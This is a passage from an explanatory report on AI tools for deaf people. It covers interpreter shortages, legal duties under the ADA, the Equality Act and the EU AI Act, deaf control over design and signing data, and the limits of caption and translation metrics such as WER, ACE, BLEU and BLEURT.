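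People disagree about how scarce interpreters are. De Meulder reports that many interpreters in Sweden will soon retire and that Germany has a shortage, while interpreters in Finland worry that there isn't enough work. Hickman and colleagues accept that rural areas and specialist fields lack interpreters, but say that other UK interpreters are underemployed because of poor booking systems, and that low pay drives interpreters out of public services. Where these are the problems, a hospital could get more interpreting by paying better and organising its bookings. Training more interpreters is another option. Cregor (2026), in *Jewish Deaf Association trains BSL workers to interpret at hospital appointments*, reports that a London charity is preparing its own staff for this work because the National Health Service (NHS) has too few interpreters. But interpreters take years to train, so this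 won't help a patient who has an appointment tomorrow.

When interpreters really are scarce, software can do a lot of good even if it is worse than a human interpreter. Suppose a hospital has 200 visits a year from deaf patients but can find interpreters for only 100. The table uses the same invented values as before: 4 units for a visit with an interpreter, 2.25 for one with the app and 0 for one with neither.

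| What the hospital provides | Total benefit to patients | Cost to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters for 100 visits, nothing for the rest | 400 | £15,000 |
| The app for all 200 visits | 450 | £1,000 |
| Interpreters for 100 visits, the app for the rest | 625 | £15,500 |

Replacing every interpreter with the app would increase the total benefit, because patients who had nothing would gain more than the others lost. This is the strongest argument for replacement, and a hospital could make it in good faith. But using both is better still. Compared with the app alone, it gives patients another 175 units of benefit, worth £17,500 at £100 a unit, and costs the hospital another £14,500. A hospital that considered only its own budget would therefore choose the worse option. The totals also don't show how the benefit is shared among patients. A hospital that used both could keep its interpreters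 for surgery, diagnosis and mental health care, where they would make the most difference.

Some deaf people want to use interpreters less even when interpreters are readily available. A deaf academic with reliable access to interpreters told De Meulder that they were fed up with the logistics, the loss of privacy and the prejudice against deaf people. They said AI "might finally free us from this system", but that saying so publicly would cause an outcry. De Meulder also quotes the deaf writers Hall, Brick and Millios, who say "if Deaf people could go without interpreters, they would."

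She describes the "access labour" of working with interpreters. The deaf person has to brief them, keep watching them, deal with their insecurities and sometimes sign differently so the interpreter can follow. Hearing people may take the interpreter for a relative or carer, or judge a deaf professional by an interpreter's poor performance. One study found that working with interpreters was a major cause of impostor syndrome among deaf academics. Deaf people don't have to reassure software, and they can use it late at night. A phone on the table also attracts less attention now that hearing people use speech recognition.

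The academic's reluctance to speak publicly is easy to understand. People with excellent English and good equipment can gain from using AI instead of an interpreter, and they lose little if it fails, because they can write or call an interpreter next time. But if they say publicly that they no longer need interpreters, a government may cut the service for everyone, including people who can't read captions well. Institutions should therefore be careful about treating one satisfied user as representative of others.

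### When interpreting is the default

De Meulder argues that, over more than four decades, governments in many wealthy countries have come to treat providing an interpreter as the same thing as providing access. When deaf people are excluded, the usual response is to train more interpreters. This changes little about the institution, which still has hearing staff, spoken meetings and forms in the national language, and expects one interpreter to make them accessible.

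The problem is clearest in schools, where an authority may put a young deaf child in an ordinary class with an interpreter and regard the child as included. But the child may have no classmate to sign with and learn much of their sign language from the interpreter, who probably learned it as an adult. De Meulder and other researchers call this an "illusion of inclusion".

AI developers use interpreters' signing as training data, measure their systems against interpreters, and promise to do an interpreter's job for less. De Meulder finds that developers even cite her criticism of interpreting services as a reason to replace interpreters with software. In her view, this software preserves the arrangement she was criticising. At a medical appointment, for example, the doctor still can't sign, and the deaf patient still has to adapt, perhaps by signing in the way the software recognises best.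 She would prefer technology that supports the ways deaf people already combine signing, writing and other means of communication.

This helps explain how a deaf person can dislike depending on interpreters and still oppose replacing them with AI. It also widens the options to include changes that remove the need for interpretation in some situations. For example, a clinic could employ a nurse who signs, or let patients book by text so they don't need someone to phone for them.

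Deaf people will still need interpreting in some settings. No hospital could staff every specialty with fluent signers, and a deaf defendant can't count on having a judge who knows ASL. De Meulder objects to ranking AI against human interpreters, but a patient who must choose between them for an appointment has to compare them. Her argument is most useful to people planning services over the long term, because it gives them a reason to ask what a deaf person is trying to do before deciding who or what should interpret.

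### What the law requires

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires public bodies and businesses open to the public, including private hospitals, to communicate effectively with deaf people. They must provide interpreters, captions or other aids where necessary, and can't charge the deaf person for them. The aid required depends on how the person usually communicates and on the length, complexity and context of the exchange, so pen and paper may be enough for buying a sandwich but not for discussing chemotherapy.

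State and local governments must give "primary consideration" to the aid the person asks for. They can provide something else only if it is equally effective, or if the requested aid would impose an undue burden or fundamentally change the service. Under the ADA, private businesses should consult the person but can choose the aid themselves, as long as it is effective. The Affordable Care Act requires health care providers that receive federal money to meet the stricter standard for governments.

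The ADA's regulations define a qualified interpreter as one who can interpret effectively, accurately and impartially, including any specialised vocabulary. For video remote interpreting (VRI), they require smooth video, a sharp picture that shows the interpreter's face, arms, hands and fingers, clear sound, and staff who know how to set it up. They contain no equivalent standards for AI interpreting. A hospital may therefore use AI, but it must be able to show that the communication was effective. With current tools, effective communication would be much easier to show for directions to the X-ray department than for consent to surgery.

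Federal officials and campaigners continue to enforce these duties. In September 2026 the US health department, HHS (2026), announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over the care of a deaf patient in its emergency department. The Hearing Review's *Civil Rights Group Sues Three Telehealth Providers* (2026) reports the Equal Rights Center's November lawsuit alleging that three companies failed to provide ASL interpretation and live captions. The allegations are unproven, but the case could help settle what providers owe deaf patients in video appointments.

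Patients who sue a private provider under Title III of the ADA can get a court order but no damages. In 2022, in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller*, the Supreme Court ruled against a deaf and legally blind woman whose physical therapy provider had refused her an ASL interpreter. She had sued under two other federal laws, and the court held that neither allowed damages for emotional distress. Such rulings reduce the share of a patient's loss that the provider has to pay, which increases its financial incentive to cut interpreters.

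The UK's Equality Act 2010 requires service providers and employers to make reasonable adjustments, which can include paying for an interpreter. Cost is one factor in deciding what is reasonable, so an employer could newly argue that an interpreter is unreasonably expensive when a cheap app is available. The employer would still have to show that the app removed the disadvantage. Public bodies must also consider how their decisions affect equality. Hickman and colleagues treat consulting deaf people before buying AI as a legal necessity, and cite official guidance that this duty implies meaningful engagement. But the duty is to give equality proper consideration, so a public body can meet it and still choose the cheaper system.

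The British Sign Language Act 2022 recognises BSL as a language of England, Wales and Scotland and requires government departments to report on how they promote it, but it doesn't give individuals a right to an interpreter. NHS bodies in England are also supposed to record and meet patients' communication needs under the Accessible Information Standard. In November 2025 Atkinson was still calling on the government to enforce the standard, and to strengthen it by bringing a section of a 2022 health law into force. The British system is weak mostly because its rules are poorly enforced, and buying AI won't fix that.

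The European Union's AI Act places its main requirements on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. These uses include selecting job applicants, so a European version of the complaint against Intuit and HireVue could fall under the Act. Sign language translation is not classed as high-risk, even in a hospital. The Act's preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example of a preparatory task that poses limited risk. Hickman and colleagues note that the Act requires an assessment of how certain high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, but a hospital that buys a signing avatar would probably not have to do one.

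The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Another EU law, the European Accessibility Act, may do more to encourage signing avatars. Since June 2025, it has required many businesses and public bodies to make their services accessible. De Meulder says developers cite this duty and the shortage of interpreters to justify avatars for live broadcasts, although deaf communities prefer human signers. The AI Act's transparency rules, most of which began to apply in August 2026, require developers to mark computer-generated video as artificial. That mark can help establish that a computer produced the signing, but a deaf viewer also needs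 to know whether someone who signs has checked it.

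## Giving deaf people control over design and data

Companies that make sign language technology often say they build it with deaf people. This can mean that they paid a deaf person to try an app for an hour, or that deaf people decided whether the app should go on sale. Much of the distrust reported in the surveys is about who runs the work and who profits, so better software alone won't remove it. Deaf people also need some control over what developers build and what happens to recordings of their signing.

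### What each kind of participation can change

Suppose a company is making a sign-to-text app for hospital reception desks. Deaf people could take part in four ways.

| Role | What deaf people do | What they can change | What they can't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Sign to a nearly finished app while the company records its errors | Faults in the app | Its purpose |
| Consultation | Give opinions on the company's plans | Whatever the company agrees to change | Whatever it doesn't |
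| Joint design | Help decide what the app does and what data it uses | Its purpose and features, if they join early | The launch, if managers overrule the team |
| Power to stop a release | Withhold approval until the company meets agreed conditions | Whether and when the app launches | What other companies release |

Testers may discover that the app misreads the sign for "allergic", but by then the company has spent most of its budget and is unlikely to ask whether patients would rather book appointments by text. Deaf people who design the app jointly with the company can settle that question before anyone writes code. Giving deaf people the power to stop a release also affects early decisions, because the company then has a reason to find out their conditions at the start. But this power alone doesn't let them create a better product, so it works best alongside joint design.

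Deaf leaders complain that developers usually involve them too late. In a foreword to Hickman and colleagues' report, Robert Adam of the British Deaf Association and Joseph Murray of the World Federation of the Deaf describe developers who choose solutions and then ask Deaf people to validate them. The report recommends permanent Deaf advisory groups with decision-making authority inside the British government's digital service. It also recommends an independent body, with a Deaf majority, to monitor systems and handle complaints.

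*Lessons in co-creation* (De Meulder, Van Landuyt and Omardeen, 2024) describes the role of the European Union of the Deaf (EUD) in two European projects, EASIER and SignON, which received €4 million and €5.6 million respectively to develop translation apps between 2021 and 2023. EUD was a full partner in both projects and led the work on user involvement in EASIER, but neither project had a deaf academic as its principal investigator.

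SignON's team first planned for its app to support live conversations at work, and considered using it for emergency news broadcasts if the quality matched a human signer's. Users rejected some of these ideas, which led the team to limit the app to low-risk situations, but only towards the end of the project, when much of the work was done. The team then demonstrated it mainly for hotels and restaurants. This account relies on informal observations by two EUD staff members, so the technical partners might describe the projects differently.

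### Google's AI Sign Language Advisory Committee

Google set up its AI Sign Language Advisory Committee to guide the release of its sign-to-text model, SL2T. Google DeepMind describes the committee as "many global Deaf organizations and subject-matter experts." It calls this participatory governance and says the communities most affected directly influence its priorities. The committee and the company wrote SL2T's impact report together, and Google DeepMind plans to do the same for all its major sign language releases.

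The announcement doesn't name the committee's members. It leaves out how Google chose them, whether it pays them, whether they can publish disagreements, and whether they could have delayed or blocked the release. It gives no example of a decision they changed. On this evidence, the committee advised Google and helped write one document. It may have had more power in private, but signers outside the committee can't tell.

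Writing the report together still has some value, because members could have refused to put their names to claims they thought were false, which would have embarrassed Google. But describing a product's limits in a report doesn't enforce them, and Schenck still presented the feature as an interpreter. Google doesn't control what journalists write, but a committee with the power to withhold approval could have required Google to show those limits in the app whenever someone opens it for a conversation.

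Google could answer most of these questions by publishing the members' names and pay, the advice they gave, and its reply to each recommendation. Companies are at least discussing the subject with deaf people. In April 2026, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and NVIDIA attended a meeting of 220 people, most of them Deaf. Speakers discussed who holds power over sign language AI, according to Boston University's *The First SLxAI Summit on Sign Language Technology*. The university's summary mentions new industry partnerships but no specific commitments from the companies.

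### How engineers and signers plan a project

Engineers and signers may not want to discuss the same things when they work together. In *Exploring Collaboration to Center the Deaf Community in Sign Language AI*, Kamikubo, Glasser and colleagues (2025) surveyed 35 machine-learning practitioners, 19 of whom had already worked on sign language technology, and 10 deaf or hard-of-hearing ASL users.

Both groups wanted their work to have practical benefits, but they disagreed about what to work on. Nine of the 10 signers gave priority to real-time translation from signing into speech. The practitioners' most popular topic was sign language understanding, which 57% of them chose but only one signer did. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because software has to understand signing before it can translate it. The practitioners may have chosen a research problem they would have to solve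 before they could build the product the signers wanted. But a team can work on understanding for years without producing anything a signer can use.

The groups also had different reasons for choosing a project. The existence of a dataset strongly influenced practitioners, which may help explain why so many researchers kept testing their systems on the same broadcasts signed by interpreters. Signers cared more about a project's effect on society, whether Deaf advocates took part, and how well their colleagues could sign. Their biggest difficulty in working with hearing people was communication, including a shortage of interpreters and uneven interpreting quality.

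Many of the practitioners surveyed by Kamikubo and colleagues knew little about deaf people. About half thought "hearing impaired" was an acceptable term, and many who had worked on sign language technology rated their own ASL at zero. The survey found no significant difference in Deaf awareness between practitioners who had worked on this technology and those who hadn't. The groups had only 19 and 16 people, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it gives no reason to assume that engineers learn about deaf people just by working with sign language data.

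The researchers then paired eight ASL experts with eight machine-learning experts for two-hour video sessions. Each pair imagined they were starting a sign language AI project and wrote down questions to discuss. Each person then voted for the most important question of their own and the most important of their partner's. A Deaf researcher and a hearing researcher led each session together, with interpreters present.

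The pairs produced 150 questions, which the researchers sorted into ten themes. Both groups asked about objectives, methods, timelines and the people a project would affect. Machine-learning experts tended to ask about scope and deliverables, while ASL experts tended to ask why the project should exist and what harm it might do. On data collection, an ASL expert might ask, "Who should we recruit?" while a machine-learning expert might ask, "What are our resources?" A team needs to answer both questions, because it can't recruit a varied group of signers without the budget to do so.

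One participant warned that AI could reduce the diversity of sign languages and that this "could be a form of genocide". Engineers may find this warning hard to take seriously. Bragg and colleagues give some of the background, including the forced sterilisation of deaf people and two deaf scholars' warning that all the world's sign languages may be endangered.

The questions are public, so other teams can use them at their first meeting. But the study doesn't show that using them improves a product, because the projects were imaginary and nobody had to give up a deadline or a feature. All the ASL experts had university degrees, and most had worked on technology projects. They wrote their questions in English, which would have been harder for many other signers.

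### What people want in return for their data

Developers need data from disabled people to build tools that work for them. In *Designing an Online Infrastructure for Collecting AI Data From People With Disabilities*, Park, Bragg and colleagues (2021) asked 30 disabled people in the United States how they would feel about providing it. Six had hearing loss, profound in four cases. The others were blind or had low vision, a physical disability, or a cognitive disability such as dyslexia.

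After a 45-minute interview, participants tried contributing data. The researchers asked them to upload a self-portrait, a captioned photo of a household object, a video of themselves reading aloud or signing in ASL, and a video of themselves moving six feet to each side. They also had to type out a spoken paragraph and click on small dots.

Many participants were willing to contribute data, even without pay, if it would make AI work better for disabled people. Their worries depended partly on whether other people could already see their disability. Those with less visible conditions, such as dyslexia, might be more cautious about data that could reveal their condition. Park and colleagues recommend that payment reflect how sensitive the data is and how much effort it takes to provide.

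The effort can be much greater for some people. Travelling to a recording studio may be impossible for someone with limited mobility, which is one reason the researchers wanted to collect data online. But an online task can also exclude people or produce misleading data. In the typing task, the video included an ASL interpretation for people who couldn't hear the paragraph. A signer who relied on it would have to translate from ASL into English, while a hearing person only had to write down the words. A developer who trained a spelling checker on both sets of answers might treat a signer's good translation as a mistake.

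The participants may have been unusually willing to help. They were recruited through a rehabilitation hospital, where culturally Deaf people may be under-represented. When the researchers asked about concerns, they described a non-profit organisation working for disability justice. People might answer differently if a large company asked for the same video, particularly signers who worry that hearing people profit from their language.

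### Deciding what happens to recordings of signing

Someone who agrees to record themselves signing gives up some control over how others use the video. Bragg and colleagues treat ownership, access, collection methods and transparency as separate questions and deliberately leave them open. Anyone who creates a dataset has to answer them, even if only by accepting the defaults.

A signer might be happy for researchers to study her grammar but object to a company using her face for an avatar, so the consent form should ask about each use separately, in a language she understands well. *Joint Bilingual Navigation of Informed Consent and Intake Forms* (2025) presents a form that people can go through in ASL and written English at the same time. If a use comes up that nobody foresaw, the developer could ask her again. This is slow with thousands of people, but otherwise the developer has to guess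 their answers.

Developers who copy videos from the internet don't ask the people in them for consent. *Co-creation for Sign Language Processing and Machine Translation* (2025) lists "community involvement is not scraping" among its principles. Google DeepMind says it collected data with Deaf partners, but its announcement doesn't show how much of SL2T's 100,000 hours came from people who had agreed to this use.

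If someone withdraws a video, the developer can delete it from its own collection but can't recall copies that others have downloaded, and a model it has already trained may still reflect the video. An honest consent form would explain these limits. The developer could also promise to leave the video out of all future models and require other users of the dataset to do the same.

Paying signers once for their videos is simple, but the company keeps all later profits. Sharing those profits among signers might not give each of them much. If a company divided $1 million a year among the signers of 100,000 hours of video, each hour of video would earn $10 a year. The same money could pay for several Deaf researchers or fund a Deaf organisation. Paying signers to make the videos would cost far more. The signers of FLEURS-ASL spent five to six hours preparing each hour of video. At $50 an hour,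 the preparation alone for 100,000 hours of similar quality would cost $25–30 million, which Google could afford but a university could not.

Open datasets let small Deaf-led teams build their own tools and let outsiders look for unfair results, but they also let strangers use the videos in ways the signers would hate. FSboard, a fingerspelling dataset that Google published with the non-profit Deaf Professional Arts Network, has a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it, even commercially, if they give credit. In its documentation, Starner and Tanzer (2025) point out that this licence doesn't override the signers' right of publicity, a legal right to control the commercial use of their image. To enforce that right, though, a signer would have to discover the misuse and pursue whoever was responsible. A dataset with faces and private stories needs stricter rules than one of people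 spelling prepared phrases. For example, a committee with a Deaf majority could approve each user and purpose.

**Ownership.** The videos might belong to the signers, to the organisation that recorded them, or to a Deaf organisation on behalf of a community. *Including Signed Languages in Natural Language Processing* (2021) argues that signed languages belong to the Deaf community and that researchers should avoid exploiting them as a commodity. This is a moral claim, since copyright can protect a recording but not a language. Developers could act on it by transferring the recordings to a Deaf organisation, which would then decide who can license them.

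Whoever controls the dataset also has to decide what the signing means. In Gallaudet University's discussion of ASL and AI, the linguist Miako Villanueva explains that someone has to choose a label for each sign and apply it consistently. If hearing staff label a regional sign as a mistake, the software will learn to treat it as one, even if the signer consented and was paid fairly.

### Starting from what deaf people already do

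Deaf people can have a say in every decision about an app's design and still be working towards a goal that hearing people chose. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) criticises much accessible technology for this reason. "Crip" is a slur that disabled activists have reclaimed, and to "crip" something is to expose its assumptions about what a normal person is like and redesign it around disabled people's lives.

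Tang and colleagues argue that developers usually start from what a hearing or sighted person can do and build software to make up for what a disabled person can't. Hearing or sighted people then supply the correct answers for training, and disabled people contribute data or comment on the result. The researchers want developers to question that starting point, treat disabled people's methods as knowledge, and recognise the work disabled people do to make access work. For sign language AI, this would mean learning from how deaf people sign with each other instead of measuring software against hearing interpreters.

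Deaf people already translate a great deal. *Reimagining Sign Language Technologies* (Tang and Piper, 2026) studied 13 deaf people in China who make sign language videos for social media, some with nearly a quarter of a million followers. A developer could ask which parts of that work they would like help with, instead of building an avatar to replace them. A tool can also be much smaller in scope. *It only needs to work for one of us* (Huffman, Angelini and colleagues, 2025) describes one that a Deaf swimmer and a hearing ally designed around the swimmer's own experience, without trying to make it suit everybody.

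The main difficulty with this argument is that many deaf people want the translation it criticises. Nine of the 10 signers in Kamikubo and colleagues' survey put translation into speech first, and a patient whose doctor can't sign has good reason to want it. *Cripping AI* doesn't rule out translation, but it would change the design. In a shop, a deaf customer might point at a shelf, type a brand name and sign the rest. An app based on that practice would let her switch between typing and signing within a sentence, while one modelled on an interpreter would require her to sign the whole sentence.

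The researchers offer their ideas as a starting point, not a fixed method, and support them with three case studies from their own research. They have not shown that tools designed this way work better, and they give developers no rule for what to do when disabled people disagree. They have more direct evidence that personalised AI often requires extra effort from disabled users, as in the experiment where deaf people recorded sentences to improve captions of their own speech. If a company benefits from that effort, it should pay for it.

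### Cost, delay and who speaks for deaf people

Participation costs money, and deaf organisations often have to pay. EUD took part in 13 applications to the programme that funded EASIER and SignON, and 11 failed. Projects have no accessibility budget before a funder approves them, so EUD itself paid for interpreters at planning meetings. In 2018, it had only one employee available for project work. Funders could solve this with small planning grants. Even 1% of SignON's budget would have been €56,000. Cost is a more serious objection for a small start-up, though a start-up run by deaf people has less need of a separate committee.

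The few deaf researchers in the field also have limited time. Desai and colleagues support collaboration but argue that adding Deaf people to every project is not a structural solution. There are far more projects than deaf researchers, who may feel that declining a project would harm their community. Training and hiring more deaf researchers would help more in the long run. In the meantime, several companies could pay for one shared panel instead of each asking the same people for help.

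Delay can also harm deaf people who have no interpreter while they wait for a useful tool. To avoid holding back a whole product, a committee could approve an app for shopping but not for medical use, much as SignON's team narrowed its plans. It should set its conditions in advance, give written reasons and meet a deadline, perhaps 30 days. These rules would also make it harder to block a product for reasons unrelated to users, such as protecting interpreters' jobs.

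No committee can speak for all deaf people. Bragg and colleagues, four of whom are deaf, say that no single deaf person can represent everyone even within their own culture. National organisations have members and elections, so they have a better claim to represent deaf people than individuals picked by a company. But an organisation of signers may know little about what hard-of-hearing people need from captions, so a committee's members should be chosen to suit the tool. A committee for a caption app should include people who rely on captions and people whose speech the software handles badly. One for a sign-to-text app should include people who learned to sign late and users of Black ASL, as well as native signers. Anonymous surveys could add opinions that people are afraid to express in public, such as a wish to use interpreters less.

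The hardest problem is that deaf people's participation may only make a product look good. De Meulder and colleagues acknowledge that EUD gave the two European projects credibility and helped them reach deaf leaders. EUD turned down proposals it considered tokenistic, but it joined the others partly because it knew the work would go ahead anyway. That decision is reasonable, but it leaves EUD in a weak position because the company loses little by ignoring its advice. A contract can help by letting committee members publish their objections, resign publicly and stop the company from using their names. If the committee can also block a release, the company shouldn't be able to dissolve it after a disagreement.

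### A specification for captions and sign-to-text

The following specification would give users much of this control. The time limits are suggestions that a developer should settle with deaf users.

| Feature | Caption app | Sign-to-text tool |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The microphone works only after the user switches it on, and a light shows everyone that it is listening. | The camera works only after the user switches it on, and a preview shows what it can see. |
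| Storage | The app deletes the text when the conversation ends unless the user saves it. | The phone deletes the video immediately, and the server deletes the coordinates and text within an hour. |
| Sharing | Nobody trains a model on the data without separate, paid consent. Refusing doesn't remove any features. | The same rule applies, and the request is available in sign language. |
| Correction | The reader taps a doubtful word, and the app asks the speaker to repeat or type it. | The tool sends nothing until the user approves it. The user can retype or fingerspell any word. |
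| Human fallback | One button calls a human captioner. | One button calls a remote interpreter. |
| Complaint | The user can complain in writing or sign language and gets a reply from a named person within ten working days. | The same. |

Signers who find English difficult need extra help with making corrections. The tool could show dates on a calendar and doses as numbers. For common sources of confusion, it could play short questions recorded by Deaf signers, such as "Do you take this medicine now, or did you take it before?" Developers can have these questions recorded and checked in advance, so the tool doesn't need a signing avatar to ask them.

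Some of the requirements conflict. Waiting for approval slows a conversation, so a user chatting with a friend should be able to turn that step off. Deleting everything protects privacy but removes the evidence a user would need for a complaint. The app could keep the last few minutes of conversation on the user's phone, where the company can't reach them, and ask when the conversation ends whether anything went wrong. The user could then attach the relevant sentence to a complaint and delete the rest.

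The fallback button is useless if nobody answers or the user has to pay. When a hospital or employer provides the tool, the contract should require that institution to pay for the interpreter and prevent staff from hiding the button. When someone uses a free app on their own phone in a shop, no institution has agreed to pay, so the app should show a clear notice that it offers no human help and let the user write instead.

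Complaints should go to the committee as well as the company. If several patients report that the tool has misread the names of their medicines, the committee should be able to make the company switch off the tool for medical use until it has fixed the problem.

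## How to evaluate assistive AI before people depend on it

A committee with the power to stop a release needs more evidence than a single accuracy score. The same caption app can serve one patient well and mislead another, and even a patient who follows 95% of an appointment may misunderstand the dose. Testing has to show that particular people, in a particular setting, understand enough for what they are trying to do and are not seriously misled.

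Developers seldom test this directly. Experiments with deaf people take time and money, and Kafle and colleagues thought speech researchers were unlikely to run them regularly. Developers rely on automatic scores instead, so it matters what those scores measure.

### Caption scores that weight errors by meaning

Word error rate (WER) counts every wrong word equally. Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions*, proposed a score called Automated-Caption Evaluation (ACE), which gives more weight to errors that are likely to confuse a deaf reader. It first estimates the impact of each error:

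impact = 0.65 × U + 0.35 × D

U measures how hard the spoken word is to guess from the words around it. If a caption drops "dog" from "The dog was barking at the mailman", most readers can supply it, but they can't supply "Monday" when it is missing from "The meeting is scheduled on Monday". The software lists the 20 most likely words for the gap, and U is high when many of them are about equally likely.

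D measures how far the wrong word is from the right one in meaning. "Request" is close to "requested", while "launch" is far from "college". When a word is missing or added, there is no pair to compare, so D is 0.05 times the number of letters in the word. Kafle and Huenerfauth chose the weights, 0.65 and 0.35, to fit the results of an earlier experiment in which 30 DHH people answered questions about passages containing recognition errors.

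The score for a sentence with N spoken words and n errors is

ACE = largest impact / (log N − log n)

A higher ACE score means a worse caption. The overall score counts only the worst error, because one bad error can ruin a sentence. In one example, a caption changed "lead recruiter" to "relief worker" and "teams" to "chains", while another lost only small words such as "on" and "of". Each had five errors in 20 words, so both had a word error rate (WER) of 25%, but the first had an ACE score of 0.65 and the second 0.28.

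To test the score, 30 DHH people rated 45 pairs of captions for usefulness. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with ACE and 0.11 with WER, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The comparison put WER at a disadvantage because the researchers deliberately chose captions with error rates between 25% and 30%, and a score that hardly varies can't predict much. Participants could also see the correct text above the captions, unlike a deaf person in a meeting.

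ACE can underrate caption errors that matter in a hospital. If a caption drops "not" from "Do not take this medicine with alcohol", D is only 0.15 because the word has three letters, while dropping "medicine" gives a D of 0.40. Unless "not" is noticeably harder to guess than "medicine", the caption that reverses the advice gets the better score.

### How well the scores match viewers' opinions

A much larger study, *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, tested WER, ACE2 and NER on 70 clips of live American television. ACE2 is a later version of ACE that uses a neural language model to judge which words are important. For NER (number, edition and recognition), trained evaluators grade each error by severity and count missing speaker labels and wrong punctuation. Regulators in the UK and Canada have adopted NER, on which a score of 98 out of 100 counts as good.

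The 216 participants rated each clip's captions from 1 to 7. Some were the original broadcast captions, most of them probably made by people, and others came from speech recognition. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the average ratings when the captions had no delay.

| Score | Broadcast captions | Automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| ACE2 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
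| NER | 0.65 | 0.38 |

For automatic captions, word error rate (WER) had a correlation of 0.39 with the ratings, so it accounted for only about 15% of the differences in ratings between clips. ACE2 did no better than WER, and 70 clips are too few to tell which of the three metrics is best.

Broadcast captions had an average word error rate (WER) of 34%, twice the 17% for automatic captions, yet viewers rated the two about equally. A hospital that used WER to compare an app with a human captioner could therefore underrate the human.

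None of the three scores measures delay, which viewers disliked. A two-second delay lowered the average rating of automatic captions from 5.20 to 4.81. The broadcast captions' original delays, about eight seconds on average, lowered their average rating from 5.09 to 3.66. A test that scores only the finished transcript will not measure this effect.

Participants also rated how much they had understood, but, as in the medical caption pilot, nobody tested them.

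### Testing what readers understood

Clinicians can judge which transcription errors matter in medical conversations. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) gave two clinicians 298 utterances by patients, each with the correct text and an automatic transcript containing mistakes. The clinicians rated how much reading the transcript alone would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition, choosing none, minimal or significant. Word error rate (WER) and the other automatic scores matched these judgements poorly. Scores designed to compare meaning did somewhat better than those that count words, but none was reliable.

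The researchers then trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge to do the same job, by repeatedly improving its instructions. On 50 new examples, it matched the clinicians' agreed answer 90% of the time. The clinicians' first answers had matched the agreed answer 94% and 80% of the time. Such a judge could save a hospital a lot of work by finding the transcripts that people should check. It shouldn't approve a tool by itself, because a judge that misclassifies one mistake in ten can't show that serious errors are extremely rare.

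Ellis and colleagues studied doctors reading patients' words, but a deaf patient reading a doctor's words may know far less about medicine and could be misled by an error that a clinician would dismiss. The most direct test is to have DHH people read the captions and then ask them what the doctor told them to do. A comparison group should answer the same questions after reading a perfect transcript. If many people in that group also get the dose wrong, the problem is probably the doctor's explanation or the question rather than the captions.

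Researchers are starting to test sign language translation in a similar way. *SLU-2K* (2026) is a benchmark that uses questions to test whether translations keep the meaning of the signing.

### What BLEU and BLEURT compare

Most tests of sign-to-text software still compare its English output with a reference translation. The BLEU metric does this by counting matching runs of one to four words. For example, if the reference is "She stopped taking the blood thinners on Monday", an output containing "the blood thinners" matches a run of three words.

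| Translation | One word | Two words | Three words | Four words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She started taking the blood thinners on Monday | 7 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 71 |
| On Monday she quit her anticoagulants | 3 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The dangerous translation scores 71 and the correct one scores zero. BLEU multiplies the four fractions, takes the fourth root, and penalises translations that are too short. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, which evens out some of these chance results but doesn't make it a measure of safety.

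*A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* measured how wording affects the scores of four systems that translate German weather forecasts. The researchers had a language model paraphrase each system's output. The paraphrases were meant to keep the meaning, but they cut the best system's BLEU score from 28.2 to 12.7. One remedy is to compare each translation with several acceptable versions. *Beyond a Single Reference* (2026) does this by adding five paraphrases of each reference sentence.

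BLEURT is a neural network trained on people's ratings of translations. It can recognise that "quit" and "stopped taking" mean much the same thing, so it handles paraphrases better. But it can also reward a sentence for being fluent and on the right subject. The critical study suggests that both BLEURT and language-model judges may be too lenient when a fluent translation contains a small invented detail. In one example, the reference said that the weather would slowly calm down over the weekend, but the software's translation predicted fairly dry winter weather. A language-model judge gave that translation 65 out of 100, then gave 85 to a smoother paraphrase with the same invented detail. The study had no human raters, so it doesn't show how much a signer would have objected.

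Useless translations can still get a respectable BLEURT score, as GPT-4o's did on FLEURS-ASL. In *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (2026), the newer GPT-5 scored 24.6 BLEURT on instructional videos in ASL. This was half the score of a specialised system, although GPT-5 matched almost none of the reference wording (0.10 BLEU, against 14.9 for the specialised system). Testers should therefore also publish the score that guessing would get, which they can estimate by scoring each translation against the reference for a different sentence.

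Both scores compare text with text and ignore the signing. Wang and Bono (2026) argue that translation systems can score well while neglecting the face and head movements that a conversation depends on. Testers can check for this by filming pairs of signed sentences that differ only in such a movement, for example "You take aspirin" as a statement and as a question. Software that ignores eyebrows will translate both the same way, so testers should give credit only when it gets both right.

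### What FLEURS-ASL can predict

Google DeepMind reported SL2T's score on FLEURS-ASL, a test made up of Wikipedia sentences that Deaf interpreters signed. It can test a system on single sentences or on whole passages. Tanzer also divided it so that researchers can test a system on signers from its training data or on signers it has never seen, as first-time users of an app would be. Tanzer's own model scored 37.2 BLEURT with no training on the test's signers, 39.7 after extra training on some of them and testing on others, and 42.2 when the same signers appeared in both training and testing.

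The Deaf signer scored 64.6 BLEURT on 40 of the clips but only 13.0 BLEU. The software for German weather forecasts scored twice that BLEU on its own test, which shows that a BLEU score means little outside the test that produced it.

The recordings are also tidier than daily signing. The interpreters kept the English order of the sentences, and Tanzer checked the work of two of them and sent feedback so that they could correct mistakes by recording again. Someone explaining a pain to a receptionist will hesitate, start again and perhaps sign with one hand. The interpreters did vary a lot in speed, though. The typical sentence took one of them 10 seconds and another 23. A system that does badly on FLEURS-ASL is unlikely to do well at a reception desk, but one that does well should still be tested there.

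### Rating by Deaf signers

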